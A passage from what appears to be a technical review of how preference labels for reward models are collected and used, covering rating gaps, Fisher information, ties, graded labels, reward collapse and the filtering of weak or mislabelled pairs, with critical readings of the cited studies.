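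Drift can appear within a small project too. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a certain rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. In one part of the data, the share that one of them marked was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on a different day. Each annotator's items included 80 hidden repeats, and this annotator gave 67 of them the same label both times. The researchers had shuffled the items, so the drift affected all groups of papers about equally. When a team instead rates one model's responses in March and another's in September, a difference between the two averages may only mean that its raters have become harder to please.

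## How much a comparison tells at each rating gap

If people rate two responses 52 and 50, others who compare the same two will probably split almost evenly. If the ratings are 90 and 10, nearly everyone will choose the same one. There are reasons to call either pair "informative", because the word has at least three meanings:

- how reliably a label names the better response
- how precisely it fixes the size of the difference
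- how much it improves a reward model trained on it

A wide rating gap makes it easier to identify the better response, but a narrow gap is more useful for measuring how much better it is. Advice about which pairs to collect can therefore seem contradictory because it serves different goals. The effect of these pairs on a trained model also depends on what the responses contain.

If 20 rating points equal one unit of score, gaps of 2, 30 and 80 points are score differences of 0.1, 1.5 and 4, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-rated response a 52.5%, 81.8% and 98.2% chance of winning a comparison. If a unit were 40 points, the 30-point gap would give 68% instead of 82%. A project that has both ratings and direct choices for the same pairs can estimate the number of points per unit by fitting the Bradley–Terry curve to that data.

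### Measuring the size of the difference

Fisher information is the usual measure of how precisely data fix an unknown number. Here the unknown number is d, the score of response A minus the score of response B. Let p = σ(d) be the chance that a person prefers A, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The log-likelihood of one label is

ℓ(d) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The slope of σ is p(1 − p), so differentiating gives

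ℓ′(d) = y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p = y − p

Differentiating again removes y:

ℓ″(d) = −p(1 − p)

The Fisher information is the expected value of the second derivative with its sign reversed:

I(d) = p(1 − p)

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the second derivative is the same whichever response wins, so the usual averaging over possible labels is unnecessary.

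The formula's curve linking the score difference to the chance of winning is steepest at a difference of zero, so small changes in the difference affect the votes most there. If a gap grows from 2 to 7 points, the better response's expected share of the votes rises from 52.5% to 58.7%. If it grows from 80 to 85, the share rises only from 98.2% to 98.6%, a change that would be hard to detect with a hundred votes.

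Information from independent labels adds up, so the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)) for n labels. At a gap of 80 points, this formula understates the uncertainty. If 100 people compared the two responses, about one time in six they would all choose the same one, and the best-fitting difference would be infinite.

The same pattern appears in games between players. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021) show in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that the information from a game shrinks exponentially as the gap in skill grows, so we learn almost nothing about how good a champion is from a win over a beginner. Their ranking method therefore sorts players into leagues of similar skill, then estimates each player's skill from games within a league.

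### Finding the better response

To find the better response, we can test whether p differs from one half. For a test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 80% of the time, the number of labels needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / [4(p − ½)²] ≈ 1.96 / (p − ½)²

This gives about 3,100 labels when p is .525 and about 20 when p is .818. The approximation fails for p near 1, but an exact calculation gives six labels for the 80-point gap, where p is .982. Six people would all agree only 3% of the time if the responses were equally good, but at this gap they all choose the better response 90% of the time.

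| Rating gap | Chance that the better response wins | Fisher information per label | Standard error after 100 labels | Labels needed to find the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | .525 | .249 | 4 points | about 3,100 |
| 30 points | .818 | .149 | 5 points | about 20 |
| 80 points | .982 | .018 | 15 points | 6 |

In the table, a comparison gives more information at narrow gaps, yet fewer labels are needed at wide ones, because the two columns describe different tasks. Measuring the difference accurately requires a small error, while finding the better response only requires an error that is small compared with the difference. After 100 labels, an error of 4 points is too large to tell a lead of 2 points from a deficit of 2, but an error of 15 points won't make a lead of 80 look like a deficit.

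A single vote for A is e^d times as likely if A leads by d as if B leads by d. That ratio is 1.1 for a 2-point gap, 4.5 for a 30-point gap and 55 for an 80-point gap. One vote for A is therefore almost no evidence that A is better when the gap is 2 points, but strong evidence when it is 80.

The figure of 3,100 labels depends on how sure we want to be. If we go with the majority and accept being wrong one time in five, we need about 280 labels for the 2-point gap and one label for the 30-point gap. For one pair of responses, even 280 labels are rarely worth paying for, since choosing the slightly worse response does little harm. They can be worth paying for when comparing two models, because a small average difference then affects every user.

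Neither calculation shows how much a label would improve a reward model. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of features such as the response's length or how polite it is. As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If x is the list of those differences, the information a label gives about the weights is p(1 − p)·xxᵀ. Two identical greetings have a p of .5, which makes p(1 − p) as large as possible, but x is zero, so the label adds nothing. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a study of how to choose comparisons for labelling, therefore looks for pairs with varied features and avoids pairs that are too easy, which it calls "trivial".

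### Even splits that hide a large difference

A nearly even vote doesn't prove that two responses are nearly equal. One may contain an error that most readers miss. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this possibility to the Bradley–Terry model:

q = σ(η + βΔ)

Here q is the chance that a person chooses the first response, and Δ is the difference they would see if they examined both responses fully. The multiplier β sets how much of that difference affects their choice, and η is any pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its format. If η is zero and β is close to zero, people split almost evenly however large Δ is.

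The Fisher information about Δ is β²q(1 − q). Near an even split, halving β cuts the information to a quarter, so it takes four times as many labels to reach the same precision. More labels also can't separate β from Δ. The votes depend only on their product, so a large difference that people barely notice can produce the same votes as a small one they see clearly.

To illustrate this, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The original researchers set the angles, so the true difference was known. Participants' sensitivity to that difference, β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a difference of one step, the least sensitive participant would need about 160 choices to pass the test above, and the most sensitive about 10.

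A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. It carried only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, because the closer bar was equally likely to be either option whether the difference was large or small. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for equal bars to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. An annotation platform could easily record response times, but they would be harder to interpret for text because they also depend on how much there is to read.

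### How many judgments real comparisons need

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the same kind of test to pairs of models. The study uses votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, and from MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed prompts and explicit rubrics. It covers 34 pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each on Arena, and 15 pairs on MT-Bench. A decisive vote names a winner, and the main analysis drops ties.

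The preference margin, δ = p − ½, measures the difference between two models, where p is now the share of decisive votes that one model wins. Lee asks for a 90% chance of detecting the difference instead of 80%, which requires about 2.63/δ² votes. The smallest margin a project can reliably detect is therefore about .16 with 100 decisive votes (a 66–34 split), .07 with 500 and .05 with 1,000.

| Position among the model pairs | Arena margin | Votes needed | MT-Bench margin | Votes needed |
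|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | .082 | 395 | .047 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | .190 | 73 | .187 | 75 |
| Median | .321 | 26 | .285 | 32 |

Most of these pairs are easy to rank. The median Arena margin is equivalent to a gap of about 30 points under the conversion used above. Close pairs require many more votes. On Arena, 6 of the 34 pairs had margins of .10 or less, and their median margin of .072 requires about 506 votes. On MT-Bench, 3 of the 15 pairs were this close, and their median margin of .037 requires 1,878 votes. Lee concludes that an evaluation without a clear winner often had too few votes and doesn't show that the models are equally good.

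That conclusion follows from the formula, but the estimates for close pairs are uncertain. With 200 votes, a margin near zero has a standard error of about .035, so a measured margin of .072 could really be half that, which would quadruple the votes needed. The problem is worse in Lee's additional data on computer code, where a pair of models needed only 10 decisive votes to be included and 41% of pairs had margins of .10 or less. A model that truly wins 70% of the time will still win between 4 and 6 of 10 votes about a third of the time, making the pair look close.

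Small pilot studies have the same weakness. In one of Lee's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that a full study needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, and if it were 50%, no number would be. It is safer to decide in advance which margin would matter and collect enough votes to detect it.

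Lee also argues that MT-Bench's curated prompts produce larger margins, but all three MT-Bench margins in the table are smaller than the Arena ones. An analysis with equal numbers of votes does favour MT-Bench, though judging by its sample counts it includes many more Arena pairs than the 34. Lee attributes the larger margins to preferences varying about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena. However, almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models, so nobody can separate differences between prompts from disagreements between voters.

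### Where ties occur

A small margin between two models can come from responses that are hard to tell apart or from large differences that cancel out. If one model is far better at coding and the other is far better at poetry, each may win half the votes even though one response is much better than the other in nearly every pair.

Tie rates help separate these cases. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among those with margins of .10 or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575, so closely matched models tend to produce more responses that people can't tell apart. The relationship is moderate, and if it was calculated from the 34 pairs in the main analysis, the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to −0.29.

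Even among the closest models, people named a winner in nearly four fifths of the votes. Some of those votes may be little better than guesses, but others probably reflect clear differences between responses that cancelled out across votes. The models' overall win rates therefore don't reliably show how far apart individual responses are.

Lee tried counting each tie as half a vote for each model. The margin at the 10th percentile fell from .133 to .105, and the votes needed rose from 186 to 300. The .133 differs from the .082 in the main results, so this check may use a different selection of pairs. The increase seems overstated, because counting ties as halves lowers the variance of the votes and the formula doesn't allow for that. If 21% of votes are ties, collecting 186 decisive votes takes about 235 total votes, and counting ties as halves should require about the same number.

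Dropping ties makes sense if the only aim is to find the better model. But a tie suggests that the two responses are close, so dropping it discards evidence about the size of the difference.

### What graded labels add

Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" keep more of that evidence. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on them with ordered logistic regression, a standard method for ordered categories. The model assumes that a person perceives the score difference s with some random error, and that six thresholds divide the possible values into seven grades, from "much worse" to "much better" with a tie in the middle. If ζ_k is the upper threshold of grade k, then

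P(grade k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − s)

The chance of a particular grade is the difference between two of these probabilities. Training estimates the thresholds together with the reward model, so nobody has to decide in advance how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring the first response mirror those for preferring the second.

We can calculate how much information such a label carries. Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, so people call a perceived gap of up to 10 points a tie, 10 to 30 points "slightly better", 30 to 60 "better" and anything larger "much better".

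| Rating gap | Information from a choice between two | Information from seven grades |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | .249 | .322 |
| 30 points | .149 | .315 |
| 80 points | .018 | .201 |

At a gap of 80 points, a graded label carries about 11 times as much information about the size of the difference as a label that records only the winner. Nearly everyone agrees on the winner, but the proportions who answer "better" and "much better" still depend on how large the gap is. At 2 points, the gain is less than a third, which would reduce the labels needed to find the better response only from about 3,100 to about 2,400. The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds for these grades, which is doubtful if annotators have had different training.

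An earlier paper, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), compared reward models trained on coarser and finer labels. Finer labels gave higher accuracy both on data like the training data and on other data.

In their main experiments, Afsharrad and colleagues instead studied how best to use grades once a project has them. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two HelpSteer datasets and tested them on two collections of preference pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The three older methods in the comparison also use the grades, but each requires the developer to choose a number, such as a minimum score difference or a weight.

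The symmetric version of the new approach had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and test. An older method won in four, and another version of the new approach won in one. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the symmetric version scored 63.8% on RM-Bench and 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 62.8% and 76.8% for the best older method.

Chance could explain these small gains, because the researchers used a single random seed. In a test with deliberately wrong labels, they randomly moved a proportion of the training grades one step up or down. The RewardBench average was 84.3% with no grades changed, 80.8% with three quarters changed and 84.6% with all of them changed. The additional errors are unlikely to have improved the score, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

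The same test suggests that, for choosing the better response, the exact grade matters less than which response it favours. A one-step change can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. When the researchers instead replaced every grade with a random one, the average fell to 53.2%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that ignored the grades. On RewardBench, the ordinary model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the symmetric version 282, or 35% fewer. This is more direct evidence that grades help, although it comes from one language model and one dataset. On wrongly ranked pairs, the average score difference was 3.83 for the ordinary model and 0.50 for the symmetric one, which the researchers take as a sign that the new model makes milder errors. Part of the drop may come from the scale, because the method's penalty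 on large thresholds also keeps scores small. Dividing each model's score difference on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical difference on correctly ranked pairs would make the comparison fairer.

A model trained on grades can also predict how strong a preference will be. On 448 unseen pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. If the test pairs have the same mix of grades as the full dataset, always predicting a tie would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one step 55%. The model has therefore learned something about the size of differences, but its exact predictions are only modestly better than always predicting a tie.

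The older methods did worse than the constant guess. They were exactly right on at most 16.1% of unseen pairs and within one step on at most 48.7%. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the thresholds have to be learned during training rather than added afterwards. But they fitted the older models' thresholds on the pairs used to train those models, where score differences tend to be too large. One older method came within one step on 77.8% of the training pairs but only 48.7% of the unseen ones. Fitting its thresholds on a separate set of pairs might have closed part of the gap.

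## Recording that both responses are poor or both are good

Two responses rated 10 and 12 produce the same comparison as two rated 92 and 94. If 20 rating points equal one unit of score, the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-rated response a 52.5% chance of winning in both pairs, and the training loss is 0.64 for both. A project has to record more than the winner to show that one pair was bad and the other excellent.

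### When the missing level matters

The level of the scores doesn't matter when a developer only needs to rank responses to the same prompt. If a chatbot generates four answers and shows the one a reward model scores highest, adding 5 to all four scores doesn't change which answer it shows.

It does matter when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold or with scores on other prompts:

- A chatbot might answer only if its best draft is good enough, and otherwise say it doesn't know. The reward model has to tell a best draft rated 12 from one rated 94.
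- A developer might filter a million responses to different prompts and keep the good ones as training examples. Keeping the best response to each prompt would include the least bad answer to every prompt the model failed.
- A team might want to find out whether its model fails a whole class of prompts, such as legal questions in Polish. Two versions that are equally bad at them will each win about half the comparisons, and so will two versions that are equally good.

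A reward model trained on comparisons may still partly learn how good responses are in absolute terms. In many training pairs, only one response contains a factual error, and the model can learn from these pairs that errors lower the score. It may then give low scores to a set in which every response contains an error. But it can learn this only about faults that sometimes appear in one response to a prompt and not in the other. If every model fails the Polish questions in the same way, no comparison shows that the shared answer is bad.

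### Adding a tie option

The simplest addition to a two-way choice is a third answer, "equal". It separates close pairs from clear ones, but a tie between two terrible responses is recorded the same way as a tie between two excellent ones.

Offering a tie option also makes people agree less. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, had crowd workers decide which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. They collected at least three judgments on each of 792 pairs, once with a tie option and once without. Fleiss' κ was 0.498 without the option and 0.253 with it. Workers chose "equal" in 39% of their judgments, and they disagreed mostly about when to use it. When the researchers recorded only whether each worker had called a tie, κ fell to 0.073.

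The tie option also made the results harder to turn into a ranking. If page A is better than B and B is better than C, A should be better than C. The workers' combined judgments were consistent in this sense for 96% of triples without ties and 75% with them. Among triples with at least two ties, the figure was 32%. Some of this inconsistency is unavoidable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to one that people do notice.

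Hui and Berberich conclude that forced choices are better, partly because they matched the judgments of trained assessors more closely (Cohen's κ of 0.530, against 0.419 with ties). But the trained assessors had given both pages the same grade in 216 of the pairs, and the 0.530 depends on counting half of the workers' forced choices on these pairs as right. Counting all of them as wrong gives 0.358.

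The tie option did better on the other 576 pairs, where the trained assessors did prefer one page. When the workers had to choose, they picked the wrong page in about 19% of these pairs. When they could call a tie, they did so in 31% of the pairs and picked the wrong page in 7%. They were therefore right about 90% of the time when they named a winner, up from 81%. A project that drops ties would get fewer preference pairs from the same budget, but more accurate ones. The exact trade-off may differ for chatbot answers, since judging them is a different task from judging web pages.

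### Training on ties

Ties were common in the preference data of 2024. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found equal scores in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and ties in 29.4% of a Chatbot Arena conversation dataset. They also found equal scores in 12.1% of pairs in a popular version of UltraFeedback that labels one response in every pair "chosen". In one of these pairs, both responses correctly said that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer and choreographer, and GPT-4 scored both 8.5.

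Guo and colleagues adapted DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, so that it could use ties. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, their model is

P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

The positive number α sets how large a difference people need before they name a winner. With α = 0.5, two responses with equal scores have a 24% chance of a tie, and each has a 38% chance of winning. Training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. Ordinary DPO has no label for ties, so training it on a tied pair raises one response's score relative to the other's.

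The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, with both methods and measured how often it preferred the right response in pairs without ties.

| Training data | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Adding ties made the new method slightly less accurate on UltraFeedback and more accurate on the Arena data. Both changes are small. The UltraFeedback test has 1,500 pairs, so each accuracy measured on it has a sampling error of about one point. The Arena gain also depends on α. The figures in the table match those in an appendix for α = 0.1. With α = 0.5, the researchers' stated setting, adding ties raised accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.9%. With α = 0.1, the model's predicted probability of a tie never exceeds 5%,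 even though 17% of the Arena training pairs were ties.

On six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the new method averaged 71.0 and DPO averaged 66.2 when neither used ties. With 20% ties, the new method barely improved, to 71.2, while DPO rose to 70.8 even though it can't represent ties. With 30% ties, DPO fell back to 65.6. These swings suggest that the results varied a lot between training runs, which makes it hard to credit any gain to the ties.

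Even if training on ties helps, it doesn't recover whether both responses are poor or both are good. The formulas use only d, the difference between the two scores, so a pair rated 10 and 12 has the same chance of a tie as a pair rated 92 and 94. Guo and colleagues chose a model with this property because the score that DPO uses contains a term for each prompt that is impractical to calculate. Subtracting one response's score from the other's removes that term.

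### Asking whether the better response is good enough

Replacing "equal" with "both good" and "both bad" would separate the two kinds of tie. Hui and Berberich mention earlier research in which people could call two documents equally relevant or equally non-relevant, and Chatbot Arena lets visitors vote that both answers are bad.

However, one bad response can be worse than another. The table shows what a project would record from a person who calls gaps of less than 5 points a tie and considers any response rated below 50 unacceptable.

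| Ratings of A and B | With a tie option | With "both good" and "both bad" | With a tie option and a second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 | tie | both bad | tie, not good enough |
| 92, 94 | tie | both good | tie, good enough |
| 10, 40 | B | B or both bad | B, not good enough |
| 60, 94 | B | B or both good | B, good enough |

In the third row, someone who has to pick one option can record that B is better or that both are bad, and the project loses the other fact. Two people with the same opinion may also pick different options. Asking two questions, "Which is better?" and "Is the better one good enough?", avoids both problems but takes one more click per pair.

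A developer can use the second answer in training by adding a term to the loss. If the person accepts the better response, the term is −log σ(r), where r is the reward model's score for that response. If the person rejects it, the term is −log σ(−r). This treats the answer as a comparison with an imaginary response whose score is fixed at 0. For a rejected response, the term is 4.6 if the score is 4.6, but 0.03 if the score is −3.4. Adding the same amount to every score therefore changes the loss, but it wouldn't if the loss used only comparisons between actual responses.

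The main drawback is that "good enough" depends on who answers and when. A harsh rater rejects more responses, and Chatbot Arena's visitors rejected both responses more often over time even when the models hadn't changed. A project that relies on the second question therefore needs shared items to compare raters and anchor items to track drift. The answer is also crude because it doesn't distinguish a response rated 55 from one rated 94.

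### Discarding pairs of poor responses

Annotators for both HelpSteer preference datasets could choose "Neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues meant this option for responses so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. It records that both responses are poor, but neither project used it as a measure of quality. They excluded these answers from HelpSteer2-Preference, and for HelpSteer3-Preference they removed the whole pair if even one annotator chose the option.

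Removing a pair on a single vote can discard many pairs even when each annotator rarely calls one invalid. If each annotator independently has a 5% chance of calling a pair invalid, a pair with three annotators has a 14% chance of removal and a pair with five has a 23% chance. Publishing the votes in a separate file would take almost no work and would let others look for prompts on which models often fail.

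Simulated feedback can contain a similar rule. Researchers who train simulated robots on preferences often replace the human rater with a program that knows the true reward, because collecting human judgments for every experiment would take too long. Real people don't answer perfectly, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed simulated raters with various human habits. The rater compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour with total rewards R₀ and R₁. Two of the rules are

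skip the pair if max(R₀, R₁) < δ_skip

label it 0.5/0.5 if |R₁ − R₀| < δ_equal

The skip rule discards a pair when even the better clip is poor. The second rule labels a pair as an even split when the gap between the clips is small, and the loss for such a pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. If we applied the rules to ratings with δ_skip = 20 and δ_equal = 5, the skip rule would discard the pair rated 10 and 12, and the second rule would label the pair rated 92 and 94 as an even split.

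Lee and colleagues tested each habit separately with two learning algorithms, averaging over ten runs. On the hardest task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, training worked better when the rater had either habit than when it always named the better clip. Wrong labels did much more harm than either habit, and the algorithms often performed poorly when the rater made random mistakes in 10% of cases or chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities.

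These rules are still in use. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) simulated groups of 12 and 100 users with different tastes in how a robot should move. The program skipped a pair if the better clip was worth less than 10% of that user's average. It also applied four other habits at the same time, so the results don't show the effect of skipping alone.

The robot results suggest that a project can sometimes leave out comparisons between two failures without hurting training. But if a chatbot answers every legal question in Polish badly, skipping such pairs will leave the reward model with no examples from the area where the chatbot most needs to improve. A project that skips pairs should at least count how many it skips for each type of prompt, so that it can notice such gaps.

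### Collecting ratings and preferences together

Ratings record how good each response is, and preferences can separate responses that got the same rating. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose a graded preference and explained it in writing. This method gives the most information of these methods but takes the most work, since each pair needs ten ratings, a preference and an explanation. Because the ratings came first, they may have influenced the preferences.

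Having both for the same responses let Wang and colleagues compare reward models trained on each. They trained one group by regression, so that the models predicted the ratings themselves, and another on the preferences. All started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The preference models used one of three losses, where d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

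regular: −log σ(d)

margin: −log σ(d − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(d)

The margin loss requires a larger score difference when the preference is stronger, while the scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
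| Ratings, all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, regular | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences, regular | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences, margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences, scaled | 93.7 |

The best model reached 94.1 after a further adjustment to its weights, called ExPO. With every version of the preference loss, the model scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when it had first learned to predict helpfulness. The best rating model and the best preference model were 0.3 points apart, which is too little to call either better because an accuracy of 93% on about 3,000 tasks has a sampling error of about half a point.

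In HelpSteer3-Preference, published the following year, Wang and colleagues argued that RewardBench was no longer suitable for judging the best reward models. Top scores had passed 95%, and formatting revealed the better response in some tasks. In the mathematics tasks, for example, the better response had its result in a box, while the worse one had it after a heading.

More importantly, RewardBench only tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. Adding 100 to every score on half of the prompts wouldn't change the result. The comparison therefore shows that ratings are about as good as preferences for ranking responses, but it doesn't test whether ratings also capture that both responses are good or both are poor, which preferences can't record. A better test would check whether the scores separate good responses from bad ones across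 different prompts.

The best model in the table may lose the level it learned from the ratings, because its second stage of training uses only preferences, which can't correct the level if it drifts. A developer who needs the level should also keep the rating model, or continue training on the ratings alongside the preferences.

### When every prompt gets the same scores

Training a reward model on rankings alone can remove differences between prompts in the spread of response scores as well as their level. In *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) use the term "reward collapse" for when the model gives the responses to every prompt the same set of scores.

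They consider a reward model whose scores lie between 0 and 1. People have ranked n responses to each prompt, and r₁ to rₙ are the scores from the best response to the worst. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ U(r_i − r_j), summed over all pairs in which i ranks above j

U is an increasing function of the difference, such as log σ(4z), which the researchers used in some experiments. Nothing in the sum depends on the prompt or on what the responses contain. If the reward model is flexible enough to fit every ranking, it maximizes the sum by giving every prompt the same set of scores.

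Suppose four answers to "What is the capital of New Zealand?" are rated 95, 93, 8 and 5, because two are right and two are wrong. Four short stories are rated 90, 65, 40 and 15, and four bad answers to a third prompt are rated 12, 10, 8 and 6. With U(z) = log σ(4z), the best scores for four ranked responses are about 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0, so all three sets get the same scores. The second correct answer about the capital scores 0.30 below the first, and the best of the four bad answers gets the highest possible score.

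This result requires a reward model with enough capacity and training to fit the rankings almost perfectly. Every prompt must use the same U and the same number of responses. The result also requires limits on the scores, which many reward models lack. Without limits, log σ keeps increasing as the scores move further apart, so there is no best set of scores.

For the spread to collapse, the rankings must also be free of disagreement. If many people compare the same two responses and 70% prefer the first, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%, as long as any limits on the scores allow it. A pair that splits people 52 to 48 then gets a smaller score gap than one that splits them 90 to 10. Collecting several judgments per pair therefore protects against this collapse, but it still doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are poor.

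Song and colleagues observed the collapse in GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model. They trained it ten times over on 128 questions from the Stack Exchange websites, each with five ranked answers, and the scores for different questions became increasingly alike. A model with 1.3 billion parameters can easily memorise 128 rankings, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen but not that it is common in reward models trained on large datasets.

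Song and colleagues' correction uses a different U for each type of prompt. For a question with a definite answer, they use U(z) = z, which moves scores to 0 or 1. For an open-ended request, they use U(z) = −1/z, which spreads the scores out almost evenly. The developer therefore needs to know how open-ended each prompt is. They suggest asking annotators to place each prompt on a scale from −1 to 1, or having a language model do it.

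They tested this on artificial data in which longer answers were always better. The eight answers to each "open-ended" prompt had evenly spread lengths from 10 to 80 words, while most answers to "closed-ended" prompts had about 30 or 60 words. With log σ, the scores for both types converged to the same pattern, but with the correction they stayed different, including on 16 new questions. However, the researchers had assigned the types themselves and added a sentence to each prompt that revealed its type, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when a developer has to guess the type.

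Even when the prompt type is known perfectly, the correction can give badly wrong scores to responses of similar quality. With U(z) = z and four ranked responses, the optimal scores are always 1, 1, 0 and 0. If all four answers correctly name Wellington and people rank them by style, two correct answers get the lowest possible score, and if all four are wrong, two wrong answers get the highest. The correction assumes that about half of the answers to a factual question are right, which can't be known from the prompt.

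Song and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, having people rank only the acceptable responses. If the project recorded which responses people left out, the data would show when all four were acceptable and when none were.

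## Choosing, weighting and replacing pairs for training

A developer can train on all preference pairs equally, drop some, weight some more heavily, or replace the responses in weak pairs. Most training experiments on these options have used a model's scores to measure the gap between two responses, because few datasets contain human ratings on a fine scale. Their results may therefore not fully apply to gaps between human ratings.

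### Weak labels and wrong labels

To find the weak pairs, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, in a different order each time. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. In one pair, a user wanted the singer Demi Lovato's home address. The chosen response refused and the rejected one gave an address, and the strength was 9.16. In another, both responses asked a would-be runner what kind of running they had in mind, and the strength was 0.0027.

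About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength. The models had trained on these labels and still scored the rejected response higher.

To test whether strength tracked label quality, the researchers sorted separate validation pairs by strength and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of the narrow pairs near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest strength. The last figure is far below chance, so the lowest group mostly contains pairs in which one response looks clearly better to the models and to GPT-4, but the label names the other.

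The researchers then split the training data into ten equal parts by strength and trained a new reward model on each part alone.

- The lowest two parts produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing the labels in these parts improved the results.
- The next two parts produced models that were right about half the time.
- The other six produced much better models, but the strongest tenth was not the best of them. The training loss quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned surface patterns. Label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right, reduced the problem.

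GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, which weakens the check with GPT-4. If both favour long answers, for example, both will treat a label favouring a short answer as wrong, even if the annotator had good reasons for it. Narrow pairs could still be useful in a mixture, despite their poor result. A label that is right 54% of the time carries a little information, though perhaps too little to learn from with only a tenth of the data.

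Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested whether pairs with very different texts are better training data than a random sample of the same size. Those pairs were often better for a reward model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more. This isn't quite a test of narrow rating gaps, because similar texts can differ greatly in quality, as when two solutions differ only in the final number.

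Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the labels at random. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. If a fraction f of labels flips at random, a response that should win with probability p wins with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

With f = 0.3, a probability of 81.8% falls to 62.7%, and one of 52.5% falls to 51%. The better response still wins more often than it loses, but the narrow pair becomes even harder to learn from. Annotators' real mistakes are seldom this random. If annotators consistently favour longer answers, most labels can favour the worse response, however many a project collects.

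### Which response to pair with the best one

By 2025, many developers no longer asked people to label every pair. Instead, the language model generated several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The developers then paired the highest-scored response with the lowest and trained the language model on these pairs with DPO. Five responses per prompt worked well, so one might expect more to work better.

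In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of responses from 5 to 200 for four models. Performance fluctuated or fell, and it clearly declined for the instruction-tuned Llama model.

They then marked seven positions in the 200 scores for each prompt: the lowest score, the highest, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. Every combination of two positions gives a pair, so there were 21 versions of the training data for each model and 84 trained models in all. The table shows win rates (in percent, adjusted for length) on AlpacaEval 2 for four of the combinations. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model.

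| Model | Highest over lowest | Highest over 2 SD below mean | Highest over 2 SD above mean | 2 SD below mean over lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
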